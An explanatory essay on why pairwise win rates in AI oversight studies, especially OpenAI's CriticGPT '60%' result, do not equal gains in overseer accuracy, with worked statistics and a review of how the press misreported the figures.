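# What Pairwise Win Rates Can and Cannot Reveal About the Quality of AI Oversight

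## What a win rate is, and what overseer accuracy is

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce, so that people can catch errors and train the systems on reliable feedback. This gets hard when an AI writes more than anyone has time to read, or when its task requires knowledge the checker lacks. For example, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) built an automated code reviewer because AI systems were producing code faster than people could review it thoroughly. The reviewer, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, checks every code change OpenAI's engineers propose, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day.

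Researchers also build aids for the people and models that do the checking, such as critiques, which are written accounts of the faults in an AI's output, and debates, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debates raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, with no comparable gain for weaker AI judges in most settings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes AI critics as imperfect aids because they sometimes report problems that do not exist. Because these aids do not always help, anyone who builds one has to show that it improves oversight. Some studies do this by counting how often the overseer reaches the right verdict, but many others report a win rate, which is a different quantity.

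### A small example

Suppose an AI writes five short programs and two reviewers check each one. One reviewer works alone, and the other starts from an AI-drafted critique. For each program, both reviewers write a critique and give a verdict of "sound" or "faulty". A third person, who does not know which reviewer wrote which critique, reads both and says which is better. Someone then runs a thorough test suite to find out which programs are faulty.

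| Program | Test suite | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with AI | Better critique, according to the third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | faulty | sound | faulty | with AI |
| 2 | sound | sound | sound | with AI |
| 3 | faulty | faulty | faulty | with AI |
| 4 | sound | sound | faulty | alone |
| 5 | sound | sound | sound | alone |

Each reviewer here is an overseer, the person, model or team that checks an AI's output and gives a verdict or critique. The third person is a rater, a person or model that compares two overseers' work, or two outputs, and says which is better. Each program is an item, one task on which the rater makes a comparison. The reviewer who works alone is the comparator, the baseline that the other reviewer has to beat.

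A win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that one side wins, under a stated rule for ties. The assisted reviewer won three of five comparisons, a win rate of 60%. Overseer accuracy is the share of an overseer's verdicts that are correct, as determined here by the test suite. Each reviewer got four of five verdicts right, so both have an accuracy of 80%.

The aid therefore has a 60% win rate but did not change accuracy. It helped the reviewer find a real bug in program 1 but led the reviewer to report a nonexistent one in program 4. On the other three programs the two verdicts agree, so the rater's choice there can only reflect something else about the critiques, such as their detail or clarity. If the test suite had instead found program 4 faulty, the assisted reviewer's accuracy would be 100% and the other's 60%. The win rate would still be 60%, because the rater chose before the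 tests ran.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. They scored each verdict against a "golden label" from high-quality human raters, so accuracy in this study means agreement with more trusted human judgment. An answer of "can't confidently assess" counted as an error. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, the majority verdict on each sentence 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. Jain and colleagues call the people who checked the sentences "raters", though they were doing an overseer's job. Debate studies usually call the overseer a "judge".

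### Three quantities with one name

The example used the kind of win rate that critique studies report, which is how often raters prefer one overseer's work to another's. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports such rates for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes the CriticGPT result as a preference or per-critique comparison. The calculation doesn't include whether a critique is correct. Raters may well prefer a critique because it is right, but showing that takes separate evidence, and McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects preference rates and may make a model look better than it is.

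Debate studies also use the term "win rate". *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) defines a debater's win rate as how often the judge picks that debater's answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, the study swaps the debaters' sides and averages the two results. Here the competitors are the AI systems under oversight, and the overseer decides between them. This win rate measures persuasiveness, and it can be calculated without a record of the right answers, as Khan and colleagues intended.

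A debater's win rate measures how persuasive it is, but does not determine how accurate the judge is. If a debater argues both sides of every question, winning a share *r* of its debates when it defends the right answer and a share *w* when it defends the wrong one, its average win rate is (*r* + *w*)/2. The judge is right whenever this debater wins from the right side or loses from the wrong side, so the judge's accuracy is (*r* + 1 − *w*)/2. The win rate therefore depends on the sum of the two shares, and the accuracy on their difference. If *r* is 90% and *w* is 50%, the win rate is 70% and the judge is right 70% of the time. If both are 70%, the win rate is still 70%, but the judge is right only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A debater that faces an exact copy of itself should average 50%, however good or bad the judge is.

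The third usage counts how often the right answer beats the wrong one. It is common in work on reward models, which score AI outputs so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. In *RewardBench* (2024), each test case has a prompt and two answers, one verified as better. The reward model wins the case if it scores the better answer higher, and its accuracy is the percentage of wins. Similarly, in debates where one debater defends the right answer, that debater's win rate, *r* above, is the judge's accuracy.

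Of the three, only the rate at which right answers beat wrong ones is an accuracy by definition, and it measures accuracy only at picking the right answer from a pair. The reviewers in the example had a different task, which was to judge a single answer without another to compare it to. Guessing gets half of all pairs right, but only a quarter of the cases in the factuality set of *RewardBench 2* (2025), where the model must find the best of four answers. Which answer is "right" can also be uncertain. GPT-4o labeled the answers in that set, Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked the labels, and the researchers threw out the roughly 30% of cases on which the two models disagreed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that accuracy on a benchmark's pairs may mislead when the outputs the reward model scores during training differ from those in the benchmark.

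### The five facts a win rate needs

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) formally defines the win rate as the average probability that an output *y* from one competitor is preferred to an output *y*₀ from the other, taken over random draws of the query *x* and both outputs. The paper also proves that any score which respects both the preferences and how often each query and output occurs must be this average, or the same average with the probabilities first put through an increasing function. A score based on comparisons alone therefore always depends on the chosen competitor and queries. The definition has only two labels, one for each side, so a study that allows ties also needs a rule for handling them. That makes five facts, and a figure such as 60% has no definite meaning unless all five are known.

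1. What the raters compared. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested chatbots both by single replies and by whole conversations, and considered several ways of turning choices between replies into a win rate. The choice can matter a great deal. A chatbot that wins four replies out of six in every conversation has a win rate of 67% if one counts replies, and 100% if each conversation goes to whoever won most of it.

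2. Against what. Beating a tired reviewer 60% of the time is a smaller feat than beating an expert 60% of the time. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model, measures every model against one fixed competitor, which keeps the figures comparable with each other. Converting a win rate against one comparator into a win rate against another takes an extra assumption, such as the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength score.

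3. On which items. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the code contained naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% when people had planted the bugs. Items can even reverse an order. The AI fact-checker that beat people across Jain and colleagues' full set was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its own confidence was lowest, and people were right on 71.3% of those.

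4. Which raters, answering which question. Smith and colleagues note that experts and crowdworkers can agree on which of two models is better and still produce very different win rates. They asked separately which chatbot people would prefer to talk to, which sounded more human and which was more interesting, and a chatbot may win on one of these and lose on another. For CriticGPT the question was how good a critique was overall relative to the others on the screen, which is some way from asking whether its claims were true.

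5. With which tie rule. *Command A* counts a tie as half a win. *RoVRM* (2024), which describes a reward model for images and text, leaves ties out of the count altogether, and both call the result a win rate. With 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses, the half-tie rule gives 60% and the other rule 62.5%.

### Why researchers compare at all

A seemingly simpler method than computing a win rate is to have raters score each overseer's work from 1 to 7 and average the scores. The usual objection is that people use such scales differently, so one rater's 5 is another's 3. McAleese and colleagues collected scores from 1 to 7, but raters gave them while looking at four critiques of the same problem side by side, and the researchers used the scores only to see which critique scored higher. Citing Smith and colleagues, they explain that human ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across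 comparisons.

There is evidence for this, but it is uneven. Smith and colleagues say that people are less reliable at placing things on an absolute scale than at telling two things apart, but they take this from earlier psychological work. In their own experiments, no method was best throughout, and rating one model at a time did well when two models were similar and differed only slightly in quality. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, in which the same experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement among the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings from 1 to 5. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers evened out the numbers.

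Judging translations is closer to code review than judging paintings is, because it also involves finding errors, and simply choosing the better of two translations seems to improve agreement only slightly. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark the errors in one translation at a time, mark them in two translations side by side, or just choose the better of two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement for English to German was 0.235 with one translation at a time, 0.240 with the choice alone and 0.359 when translators marked errors side by side. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.218, 0.238 and 0.251, in the same order. Seeing two translations together seems to help most when translators also have to mark the errors.

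Comparisons are more consistent, but Zhao and colleagues point out that they yield a ranking in arbitrary units, which needed ratings to anchor it. An overseer with a 60% win rate may be the better of two excellent reviewers or of two poor ones. Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong, for instance if they all like long critiques.

Researchers also use comparisons because they often lack ground truth, an independent record of which answers are right. McAleese and colleagues wanted a method that would work on long, open-ended tasks where no such record exists. Even for code, the record tends to be incomplete. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. That test measures how many known bugs the reviewer finds, but it can't show whether anything new it reports is correct, so a person has to check.

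## The CriticGPT study and its 60% win rate

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the post that announced CriticGPT, gives a 60% win rate near the top. The figure comes from the study by McAleese and colleagues, who also measured what the critiques contained and, in a separate experiment, whether critiques helped people pick the right answer.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If those people overlook a bug, training can reward buggy code. CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's code, so that the people scoring it would miss fewer.

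The closest earlier work was *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which found that AI-written critiques helped people evaluate summaries, even though the task was not hard for them. According to *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a post about that study, the researchers also tested whether critiques made people's evaluations faster and more accurate. The effects were so small that a clear answer would have taken a huge amount of human time, and the paper does not include results from the test.

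### How the study worked

The items were programming questions and ChatGPT's answers to them, taken from OpenAI's training pipeline. The answers were mostly short pieces of Python. McAleese and colleagues used two sets, and every program in both had a known bug. For Human Detected Bugs, they chose answers that an earlier contractor had scored low because of a clear error. For Human Inserted Bugs, contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to add subtle errors, which were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

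The overseers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of tasks. In the assisted condition, the response box already contained a critique by the model, which the contractor could edit. Contractors often kept the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

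Other contractors from the same pool rated the critiques. Each rater saw four critiques of the same program together, without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own work. The raters also saw a description of the known bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned that bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", and how concise it was. Finally, they scored its overall quality relative to the others, from 1 for the worst to 7 for the best. Their instructions were to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

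The win rates come from these overall scores. Suppose a rater gives four critiques a 6, a 5, a 5 and a 2. The critique with the 6 beats the other three, the two with a 5 tie, and both beat the critique with the 2. A one-point win counts the same as a four-point win, so the win rate doesn't measure how much better the rater thought the winner was. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. McAleese and colleagues give this rule when explaining their Elo scores, which summarize the same comparisons, and they mention no other, so their win rates are best read as counting ties this way.

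OpenAI had also trained CriticGPT to do well on this question. Contractors scored sample critiques, a reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more likely to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. When CriticGPT reviewed a program, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and picked one using the reward model's score and an adjustable term for the number of passages the critique commented on. A high win rate is therefore partly a sign that the training worked. The training scores had some connection to the truth, because most came from contractors who had just planted a bug in the program and could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

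### The win rates

An appendix gives three win rates, all for Human Detected Bugs.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first side | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with CriticGPT against human alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% |
| CriticGPT alone against human alone | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| CriticGPT alone against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |

The announcement's 60% is the first of these. All three intervals are narrower than the more common 95% intervals would be, but even so, the assisted contractors' lead over the unassisted ones is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. The humans in the comparison were contractors of the kind OpenAI was using, but McAleese and colleagues think it is "surely possible" to find people who could outperform the models.

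Adding a person to CriticGPT did not visibly raise its win rate. Against unassisted contractors, the model alone had a win rate of 62.8% and the team had 60.4%. The intervals overlap, so we can't tell from these figures whether raters would prefer the model or the team. If OpenAI had only wanted to win comparisons against unassisted people, it could have left the person out.

The second and third rates both round to 63%, so they are easy to confuse. The study's abstract and OpenAI's announcement both correctly report 63%, but for different comparisons. The abstract's figure is for CriticGPT's critiques against those of human reviewers, while the announcement's is for CriticGPT's critiques against those of ChatGPT, which was prompted to write critiques but lacked CriticGPT's special training.

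### What the critiques contained

McAleese and colleagues asked for separate scores because an overall score can combine very different qualities. They imagine one critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that makes two minor quibbles and no false claims. A rater choosing between them has to weigh the value of catching the bug against the harm of the false claim, and the choice alone doesn't show how much weight the rater gave to each.

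The separate scores show that help from CriticGPT had both a benefit and a drawback. Contractors who had it wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors who worked alone, meaning that raters less often thought they had missed a clear and severe problem. But the assisted contractors also reported more nitpicks and nonexistent bugs. Unassisted contractors raised the fewest of these false alarms, followed by assisted contractors, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT. Assisted contractors were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone, so they improved on its critiques mainly by removing some of its false alarms. The win rates above don't show this improvement.

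For the programs with planted bugs, the raters checked whether each critique mentioned the one in that program. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than the human reviewers did. After reading some of the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues attributed most of the difference first to people writing shorter reviews, then to their not knowing particular Python libraries, and then to the bugs being hard to spot. If short reviews were the main cause, some of the benefit of assistance may come from starting with a page that already has comments on it.

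Length affects the other scores too. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to report the real bug, but also more likely to report one that doesn't exist. The search procedure lets OpenAI choose this balance, but McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance would be best for training. A win rate reflects the balance the raters preferred.

The raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned a known bug, which is a more objective question. Agreement on overall preference was particularly low for a sample of poorly rated ChatGPT code that lacked good bug descriptions, and considerably higher for planted bugs with descriptions. The programs behind the 60.4% win rate also came with bug descriptions, so the raters may have agreed more there than on the poorly documented code. But the win rate still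 came from asking which critique was better overall, and two contractors could easily differ on that.

Another experiment comes closer to measuring verdicts. OpenAI ran CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

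This suggests that critiques changed many verdicts, probably often for the better, since the first contractor could easily have missed something. It is weaker evidence that the new verdicts were right, because the contractors had read the critique and may have believed a false claim in it. The 24% also covers only answers in which the model had already reported a problem.

### The test with ground truth

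McAleese and colleagues also tested directly whether critiques made people more accurate. They used programming-competition problems similar to those in DeepMind's Code Contests dataset, which come with test suites that show whether a solution works. ChatGPT rarely solved the problems, so the researchers sampled many attempts to collect pairs with one solution that passed the tests and one that failed.

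Contractors from the same pool then had 20 minutes to say which solution in a pair was correct, without running the code. The researchers generated a critique of each solution and tested whether having the critiques improved pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which contractors picked the correct solution. The effect was small and not statistically significant, and McAleese and colleagues describe the results as "broadly negative".

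This result does not show that the 60% was wrong. The critic was an early model without the search procedure, and it wrote only one critique per solution. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the single critique was the main problem, because finding the solutions had taken a great many attempts and one critique was not enough to find the bugs that remained. The contractors also had less than half the time that reviewers typically took in the main study and, unlike those reviewers, could not run the code. A better critic or more time might have produced a clear gain. The non-significant result is also compatible with a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

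Still, nobody could have predicted the result of this test from the 60%. The comparisons behind that number used only programs with known bugs, so they don't measure how critiques affect a reviewer's judgment of correct code. In the contest experiment, half the solutions were correct. A false alarm about a correct solution could lead a contractor to reject it, whereas a false alarm about a faulty program makes the critique worse but leaves the verdict "faulty" correct. Model critiques contained more false alarms than human ones, so this difference could matter a great deal.

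The raters also had a description of the bug, which a working overseer lacks, so they could recognize a critique that found it. A contractor choosing between two contest solutions had to work out which of the critic's claims to believe. Someone who knows the answer may rate a critique highly even if it would be of little use to someone who doesn't, for instance because it lists the real bug among three convincing but imaginary ones.

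Another result in the study, about models rather than people, supports keeping critiques and verdicts apart. OpenAI trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program, which amounts to a verdict without an explanation. The classifiers' scores poorly predicted how well the critics did. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

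McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the contractors' performance "somewhat indirectly". In arguing for CriticGPT, they assume that catching more bugs will produce better training data. They write that the ideal test would be to train models on feedback from assisted and unassisted contractors and compare the models' code, but this was too expensive. They also note that the assumption could fail if critics introduced consistent new biases into people's judgments and training then amplified them. A higher win rate would not rule that out, especially if the raters shared the biases.

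### The announcement and the press

In the announcement's opening paragraph, OpenAI wrote that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The study measured which critique another contractor scored higher, but most readers would probably take the sentence to mean that assisted reviewers found more bugs, or judged the code correctly more often, in 60% of cases. The announcement is more accurate further down, where it says that a second trainer preferred the assisted critique more than 60% of the time.

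Even "60% of the time" is slightly loose, because the figure counts half of the ties as wins. If a fifth of the comparisons had been ties, for example, the assisted critiques would have won only about 50% outright. There is some support for the word "outperform", since the assisted critiques were more comprehensive, but they also contained more false alarms, and the 60% measures neither separately.

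Some news reports then treated the share of comparisons won as the size of an improvement. According to heise online's *CriticGPT*, people who use both CriticGPT and ChatGPT for coding "perform 60 percent better" than people who use only ChatGPT, which is a much larger claim than winning 60% of comparisons. If an unassisted reviewer finds 10 bugs, one who performs 60% better finds 16, while one who wins 60% of comparisons may find 11, or may find the same 10 and explain them more clearly. The article also misdescribed the task, since the contractors were reviewing code, not writing it, and it later described the number as a 60% improvement in avoiding errors.

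D'Cruze (2024), in *OpenAI introduces CriticGPT, an AI tool that helps coders identify bugs*, made the same mistake, writing that the model "improved code review outcomes by 60%", although the article later gives the preference result correctly. News Arena India similarly misreported the 63% figure as a 63% enhancement in identifying errors compared with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *CriticGPT* avoids this mistake by reporting that people gave better assessments "in 60 percent of cases". This correctly presents the number as a share of cases, but still treats the raters' preference as a fact about quality.

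Other reports confused what CriticGPT was being compared with. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s CriticGPT uses generative AI to spot errors in generative AI’s outputs* (2024) correctly says that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but it attributes this partly to CriticGPT's fewer nitpicks and false positives. OpenAI had offered that explanation for CriticGPT's 63% win rate against ChatGPT. It cannot explain the preference over human critiques, because people raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did. D'Cruze similarly wrote that assisted teams had fewer false positives than people working alone, but the study found that they had more. OpenAI had claimed that the teams had fewer than the model working alone.

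In its announcement, OpenAI said it was starting to build models like CriticGPT into its RLHF pipeline. But in December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had been made for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained pieces of code, while OpenAI's later reviewer can read a whole code repository and run programs. The later reviewer's developers also accepted somewhat more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because they expected engineers to ignore a tool that wasted their time.

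They evaluated this reviewer partly by the share of its comments that led engineers to change their code, which was 52.7% inside OpenAI. Unlike a win rate, this figure has no comparator, so there is no reason to treat 50% as the break-even point. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since an engineer may make an unnecessary change or ignore a correct comment. But the engineers had to work with the resulting code, so they had more reason to check whether a comment was true than a contractor comparing four critiques did.

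## How large a gain a win rate stands for

A win rate is easiest to convert into overseer accuracy when the rater cares only about verdicts and always knows which ones are right, which was not true of the raters in the CriticGPT study. Even then, a win rate of 60.4% could stand for an accuracy gain of more than 20 percentage points or of about a third of a point, depending on how many comparisons are ties and whether the win rate includes them.

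### A perfect rater

A perfect rater prefers the overseer whose verdict is right, and calls a tie when both are right or both are wrong. For the two reviewers who checked five programs, one alone and one with an AI-drafted critique, this rater would prefer the assisted reviewer on program 1 and the unassisted reviewer on program 4, and would call the other three ties. The half-tie win rate would be 50%, which fits the reviewers' equal accuracy. The rater who compared their critiques instead produced a win rate of 60%.

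In general, every item falls into one of four groups. The letters in this table stand for each group's share of all items.

| | Unassisted overseer right | Unassisted overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted overseer right | tie (*B*) | win (*W*) |
| Assisted overseer wrong | loss (*L*) | tie (*N*) |

The assisted overseer is right on the items in the top row, an accuracy of *a*₁ = *B* + *W*. The unassisted overseer is right on the items in the left column, an accuracy of *a*₀ = *B* + *L*. Subtracting one from the other removes *B*:

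*a*₁ − *a*₀ = *W* − *L*

So wins minus losses, as a share of all items, equals the difference in accuracy. The half-tie win rate adds half the ties to the wins, and ties make up 1 − *W* − *L* of the items:

half-tie win rate = *W* + (1 − *W* − *L*)/2 = 1/2 + (*a*₁ − *a*₀)/2

This holds however the overseers' errors are correlated. If the two accuracies stay the same, so does the half-tie win rate, whether the overseers miss the same bugs or different ones. Medical statisticians, who use similar comparisons to evaluate treatments, call *W* − *L* the net benefit or the win difference. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) also expresses it as twice the win proportion minus one.

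By this formula, a win rate of 60.4%, counting each tie as half a win, means a gain of 20.8 points. The CriticGPT study's 60.4% win rate isn't evidence of such a gain, because its raters judged whole critiques rather than verdicts.

The formula also limits how high the win rate can go. If unassisted overseers are already right 90% of the time, help can add at most 10 points, so a perfect rater's half-tie win rate can't exceed 55%. If a study of such overseers reports 60%, and sampling error doesn't explain it, the raters must have responded to something other than who was right.

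### The decisive win rate and the odds of being right

The decisive win rate leaves out ties, so it equals *W*/(*W* + *L*). The two accuracies alone don't determine it, because it also matters how often the overseers are wrong on the same item. The simplest assumption is that all items are equally hard and the errors are independent, so that one overseer's mistake is no clue to whether the other made one too. Then *W* = *a*₁(1 − *a*₀) and *L* = *a*₀(1 − *a*₁), and dividing gives

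*W*/*L* = [*a*₁/(1 − *a*₁)] ÷ [*a*₀/(1 − *a*₀)]

Each bracket is one overseer's odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An overseer with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1. Under these assumptions, the decisive win rate depends only on the ratio of the two overseers' odds. A rate of 60.4% corresponds to a ratio of 0.604/0.396, or about 1.53, which very different pairs of accuracies can produce.

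| Unassisted accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Ties | Decisive win rate | Half-tie win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.4% | 10.4 | 21% | 50% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 3.2 | 32% | 85% | 60.4% | 51.6% |
| 99% | 99.34% | 0.34 | 34% | 98% | 60.4% | 50.2% |

In the 90% row, for instance, assistance raises the odds of being right from 9 to about 13.7, which is an accuracy of 13.7/14.7, or 93.2%. Out of 1,000 answers, the assisted overseer alone is right on 93, the unassisted overseer alone is right on 61, and the other 846 are ties.

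The gain in points is about thirty times as large in the top row as in the bottom one, but the share of errors removed is smaller. Which measure matters more depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to trust a single verdict has little reason to care about a rise from 99% to 99.34%, but for a system that reviews 100,000 code changes a day, the same rise would prevent about 340 wrong verdicts daily.

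Independence is a strong assumption, because two reviewers are likely to overlook the same subtle bug. Suppose accuracy rises 3.2 points, from 90% to 93.2%. If the assisted overseer errs only where the unassisted one also errs, there are no losses and the decisive win rate is 100%. If the two never err on the same item, the rate is 59.5%. When errors overlap more than chance would predict, a decisive win rate of 60.4% corresponds to a smaller gain than the table gives.

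The gain also depends on how much items differ in difficulty. Suppose unassisted overseers get 99% of the easy half right and 50% of the hard half, and assistance multiplies their odds of being right by 1.53 on both. Overall accuracy rises from 74.5% to 79.9%, a gain of 5.4 points, and the decisive win rate is again 60.4%. Applying the same ratio to the overall 74.5%, as if all items were equally hard, would give an accuracy of 81.7%, a gain of 7.2 points.

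### Counting discordant items

Knowing the number of discordant items makes these assumptions unnecessary. An item is discordant if exactly one of the two overseers is right, so with a perfect rater only discordant items produce wins or losses. The gain is their share of all items, multiplied by how lopsided they are:

*a*₁ − *a*₀ = (share of discordant items) × (2 × decisive win rate − 1)

An aid with a higher decisive win rate can improve accuracy less. Suppose two aids are each tried on 1,000 answers. The first corrects 10 wrong verdicts and spoils no right ones, so its decisive win rate is 100%, but accuracy rises by only one point. The second corrects 200 verdicts and spoils 131, for a decisive win rate of 60.4% and a gain of 6.9 points. There may be reasons other than the win rate to prefer the first aid, for instance if the second aid's 131 new errors are worse than the 200 it corrects.

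Heart researchers have met the same problem. In *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024) recommend reporting the win difference (wins minus losses, as a percentage of all pairs) alongside the win ratio (wins divided by losses). One of their examples is a trial of valve replacement through a catheter in patients who were too ill for surgery. Every treated patient was compared with every untreated one, and the winner was whoever lived longer or, if both survived, stayed out of hospital longer. Treated patients won 65% of the pairs that were not ties. Because only 11.7% of pairs were ties, the win difference was a substantial 26.8 points. If 90% had been ties, the same 65% would have meant a difference of about 3 points.

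Some AI evaluations now define a win difference alongside the win rate, including *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026).

### The win rate as an effect size

A verdict is either right or wrong, but one critique can be slightly or much better than another. For scores that vary by degree, statisticians use the probability of superiority, the chance that a random score from one group is higher than a random score from another. For example, a random man is taller than a random woman in about 92% of pairs. The probability of superiority is an effect size, a measure of how big a difference is. Under certain assumptions, it converts into Cohen's *d*, a more common effect size. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

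The conversion assumes that critique quality is normally distributed in both groups, with the same standard deviation. If one draws a critique independently from each group, the difference between their scores has an average of *d* standard deviations. Because both critiques vary, the standard deviation of this difference is √2 times that of a single score. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below the point *z* standard deviations above its average. A win rate of 60.4% equals Φ(0.264), so *d* is 0.264 × √2, or about 0.37. If quality scores on a 7-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this would mean an average improvement of a little over half a point.

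A *d* of 0.37 falls between the usual benchmarks for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). But Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary and points out that an intervention that reliably reduced suicide rates would matter greatly even at *d* = 0.1. He prefers comparing an effect with others in the literature and, if possible, explaining its practical consequences.

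The conversion to 0.37 also assumes that the scores are uncorrelated, which is doubtful when both critiques are of the same program. If a bug is easy to spot, both critiques will probably be good. The difference between two scores varies less as their correlation rises, so a smaller average improvement is enough to produce the same win rate. Under the formula Lakens gives for correlated scores, a 60.4% win rate corresponds to a *d* of 0.26 if the correlation is 0.5, and about 0.12 if it is 0.9.

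All of this also assumes that raters always recognize the better critique, since mistakes would change the win rate. *d* measures the quality of critiques in standard deviations, and converting it into overseer accuracy requires measuring how much more often overseers reach the right verdict when they have better critiques.

### The same item or random items

In the CriticGPT study, raters compared critiques of the same program. The probability of superiority, as usually defined for two groups, is the chance that a random assisted critique is better than a random unassisted one, and these two critiques will usually be about different programs.

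One reason to use the same items is precision. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of one model that scores 50% on this year's exam and another that scores 60% on last year's. Last year's questions may have been easier. If both models had taken the same exam, the 10-point difference would be stronger evidence that one is better. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, similarly recommends comparisons within items because noise common to both sides cancels out.

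But the choice can also change who wins. The statistician David Hand showed this in 1992 with an artificial example, which Eckles (2023), in *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, retells. Hand's numbers work equally well as quality scores for critiques of three programs:

| Program | Unassisted critique | Assisted critique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
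| 3 | 3 | 4 |

When both critiques are of the same program, the assisted one wins two comparisons out of three, or 67%. When every assisted critique is compared with every unassisted one, the assisted critiques win only three out of nine, or 33%. The one with a score of 0 beats nothing, the one with a 2 beats only the 1, and the one with a 4 beats the 1 and the 3. The aid therefore helps on most programs, even though a random assisted critique usually loses to a random unassisted one. This kind of reversal is called Hand's paradox.

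A reversal doesn't require unusual numbers like these. Greenland, Fay and colleagues (2020), in *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*, report that with normally distributed outcomes of equal spread, a reversal is possible whenever the win rate for random pairs is between 17% and 83%. So with a 60.4% win rate from random pairs, the aid could still have made most critiques worse. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) notes that the two kinds of comparison are guaranteed to agree only under strong assumptions, such as that the treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome.

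Win rates from matched pairs and random pairs can differ widely even when they agree on the winner. Greenland and colleagues discuss a diet-drug trial in which people on the drug ended up one pound lighter, on average, than people on a placebo. When people from the two groups were paired at random, the person on the drug was lighter only 51.4% of the time. But if the drug made every person exactly one pound lighter, and we could compare each person's weight with and without it, the drug would win 100% of the time. Similarly, an aid that slightly improves every critique could win every comparison between critiques of the same program, but barely more than half of those between critiques of randomly chosen programs.

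Doctors usually can't observe how the same patient would have fared under the other treatment, so Even and Josse suggest comparing patients with similar characteristics. Oversight researchers have an easier task because two reviewers can check the same program. But no one can review the same program for the first time twice, so some comparisons will depend on which reviewer was better. Random assignment keeps differences in reviewer skill from favoring either side, but those differences can still pull the win rate toward 50%.

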